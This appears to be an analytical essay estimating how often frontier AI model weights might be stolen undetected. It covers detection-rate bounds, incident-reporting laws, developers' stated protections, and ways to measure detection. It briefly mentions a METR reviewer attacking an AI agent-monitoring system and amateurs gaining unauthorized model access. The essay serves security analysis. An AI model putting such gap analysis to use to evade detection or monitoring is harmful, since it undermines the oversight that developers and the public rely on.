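The top row of the table is about right for leakers who want an audience, because the public would almost certainly hear if a frontier closed-weight model were posted as a torrent. The absence of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that such leaks are uncommon. Thefts by a careful intelligence service belong much further down the table. If each theft had a 5% chance of discovery, the record couldn't rule out an average of three thefts per developer every year.

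The calculation assumes the same constant theft rate for every developer, which is almost certainly wrong. Frontier models have become more valuable since 2023, and their developers have added protections. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as the company makes it harder to obtain its models' abilities in other ways. If only the past year reflects present conditions, five developers provide just 5 developer-years of evidence. The bound at a 20% chance of discovery then rises from 0.75 to 3 thefts per developer per year.

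It also assumes that a theft becomes public at once or never. The OpenAI breach took more than a year to come out, and the Ding case took about 22 months from his first upload to the criminal charges. If every theft takes 18 months to become public, the latest 18 months tell us nothing. Five developers then have only 2.5 useful years each, or 12.5 developer-years in all, and the bound at 20% becomes:

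3 ÷ (12.5 × 0.2) = 1.2 thefts per developer per year

Thefts may not be independent either. Developers use some of the same software and cloud providers, so one flaw could expose several developers at once. Thefts would then tend to cluster, and a few years without one would be less reassuring than the formula implies.

The value of *d* matters most, and nobody has measured it. It would rise if developers had to report thefts and the reports became public.

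### Do developers have to report stolen weights?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their removal from the developer's systems, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

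Secretly copying a model's weights injures nobody, at least at first, so the developer would not have to report the theft under this part of the law, though it could do so voluntarily. If someone later used the stolen model to hurt people, the developer could report that harm only after learning that its model was involved.

The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals every year, starting in 2027. Even if a total is zero, any number of thefts that caused no known injuries could have occurred.

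New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. The state legislature first passed a version that covered theft and even accidental release of weights if the incident clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law, including its definition of a critical safety incident, much closer to California's. A theft without injuries would probably fall outside the amended law too.

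The European Union comes closer to requiring a report of the theft itself. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines mainly by the harm they cause. The accompanying code of practice adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the exfiltration of weights. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. The reports go to the EU's AI Office, which must protect confidential information in them.

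In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a stricter rule for the United States. Developers would have to report any unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt, within 15 days of discovering the theft or facts that gave them good reason to suspect one. This would close the largest gap in the California law, though only for large companies whose models took more than 10^25 calculations to train. But Anthropic wants the reports kept out of public records, "consistent with existing state law."

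Secrecy has a reasonable purpose, since a detailed report could help the next thief. But officials could know about several thefts while the public record still showed none. An agency could avoid most of this problem by publishing the yearly number of thefts without naming the developers or describing the methods, but Anthropic's proposal doesn't include this.

US securities rules may give investors better information than AI law gives the general public. Since late 2023, they have required listed companies to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The theft of a company's best model would very probably be material, though the attorney general can delay disclosure to protect national security or public safety.

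Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company have been publicly traded for years, and Anthropic submitted its own prospectus in October 2026. Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that the prospectus describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so this description is not a sign that anyone has stolen Claude's weights.

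Anthropic's prospectus says only that thieves might want its model weights, not that anyone has stolen them. This is weak evidence that the company did not know of a theft. The same prospectus discloses that outsiders have tried to copy and distill its models, and a company that knew its weights had been stolen would risk lawsuits for misleading investors if it told them only that thieves might want the weights. However, the disclosure can reflect only what Anthropic knew, and the company may have missed a theft.

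These rules leave a gap for the most worrying kind of case, a theft by a foreign government that causes no visible harm:

| Rule | Must the developer report it? | Would the public see the report? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably not | No |
| EU code of practice | Probably, if it signed | No |
| US securities rules | Yes, if it is listed and the theft is material | Yes, unless the government delays it |
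| Anthropic's proposal | Yes | No |

A developer can report only what it has detected, so even a strict rule would do nothing about thefts it missed.

### Does the clean record show that security works?

One way to test this is to compare two imaginary industries. In one, security is strong, and each developer loses its weights once a century on average. In the other, each loses them about three times a decade. After 20 developer-years, the chances of having no publicly known theft are:

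| Chance that a theft becomes public | Strong security | Weak security | How strongly the clean record favors strong security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 0.25% | 330 to 1 |
| 20% | 96% | 30% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 2% | 99.6% | 89% | 1.1 to 1 |

If every theft became public, the absence of known thefts would be overwhelming evidence of strong security. If only 20% of thefts did, it would be modest evidence, and at 2% it would hardly be evidence. The absence of known thefts is therefore fair evidence that security works against leakers who publish, but poor evidence that it works against spies.

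Distillation accusations add a little evidence about whether model weights have been stolen. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. A company that had Claude's weights could generate as many answers as it liked on its own computers, without paying resellers to hide its requests. If the accusation is true, the six companies probably did not have the weights of the models they were distilling. A Chinese intelligence service could still have them and not share them.

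Developers' own descriptions of their security also count against the optimistic reading. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) said that stopping the most capable state attackers would need security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved." Two years earlier, RAND had called for immediate security investment far beyond what developers seemed likely to make.

Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", a term that covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access to them. Because Anthropic defines the term by access rather than skill, an employee with the same kind of access as the person who leaked Miqu would count as sophisticated even without any hacking ability. Anthropic has some protections against such people but does not claim that they are enough.

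The February report lists ten main protections for weights. For example, employees' computers run only approved software, and people with special cloud access have to log in again every hour. Another protection rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations even if an attacker has valid credentials. These measures are sensible. Most outsiders know much less about how other developers protect their models.

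But outsiders can't tell how well the protections work. The August report also lists ten protections, but Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six. When a protection appears without a caveat, readers can't tell whether Anthropic had none or redacted it.

An honest self-assessment can also be wrong. In February, Anthropic rated one kind of biological and chemical weapons risk from its models as very low. In August, after discovering that the filters had been off, it said the risk in February had been low rather than very low. The difference is small, but the company had not considered its human feedback platforms as a source of risk. A developer could overlook a route to its weights in the same way.

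### Will frontier models leak because smaller ones did?

The opposite argument is that if people leaked LLaMA and Miqu, someone will eventually leak a frontier model. At least one security executive has used similar reasoning to reach a much stronger conclusion. After members of an online forum got access to Mythos Preview, David Lindner of Contrast Security told Fortune (2026) that "it's already been breached by China."

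Lindner reasons that if amateurs can get in, a capable state can too. That is plausible as a claim about ability, since China's government can recruit or pressure a contractor and has far more hackers than an online forum does. But the amateurs had a contractor among their members, and their route may not be open to another group. A state also has to want this model enough to risk getting caught.

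More importantly, the forum members got no weights, so their success is weak evidence that China could take the files. Lindner may well have meant only that China could use the model. Even so, he inferred a breach from how easy it looked, without direct evidence of one.

Leaks by enthusiasts are a poor basis for estimating how often states steal closed models. LLaMA, Stable Diffusion and Miqu leaked after their developers sent copies to others, a route that does not exist when a developer sends nobody a copy. Frontier weights are also larger than the leaked ones, and the people who want them most are less likely to publish them.

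But NovelAI's files leaked even though the company kept them to itself. Frontier developers also rely on other companies' computers as well as their own. According to the February report, Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own. Some versions of Claude for the US government ran in Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds. The weights were probably in several companies' data centers, even though no customer could download them.

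Because a frontier model is so valuable, Anthropic has more reason to protect one than Stability AI had to protect a model it was about to give away, but thieves also have more reason to try to steal it. We can't tell from leaks of less valuable models which effect is larger.

### What better evidence would look like

Developers could measure detection directly by staging thefts. They could hire testers to try to copy a dummy file as large and as well protected as the real weights, without warning the security staff. If the testers staged 30 independent thefts and the staff caught every one, the 95% lower bound on the chance of detection would be:

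0.05^(1/30) ≈ 90%

Ten staged thefts would support a lower bound of only 74%, and the result would apply only to thieves about as skilled as the testers. Under Anthropic's June proposal, hired experts would regularly try to break in, and these penetration tests would cover weights and insider threats. Developers would tell a government agency what kinds of weaknesses the testers found. Outsiders would learn much more from the number of attempts and successes than from a list of protections, and publishing those numbers would not reveal how anyone got in.

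Independent reviewers could also help. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can demand an outside review of the risk reports, but had not done so by August 2026. A reviewer from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. That review did not cover the security of model weights, but the same approach would work for them.

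Developers can also check whether other people's models were built from theirs. OpenAI or Anthropic could privately run the test that Zhu and colleagues used on Miqu, comparing its own models with each strong new downloadable model of similar design. A match would be very good evidence of theft. Finding no match would clear the tested model but would not rule out theft, because a government can keep a stolen copy on its own servers and never publish anything made from it.
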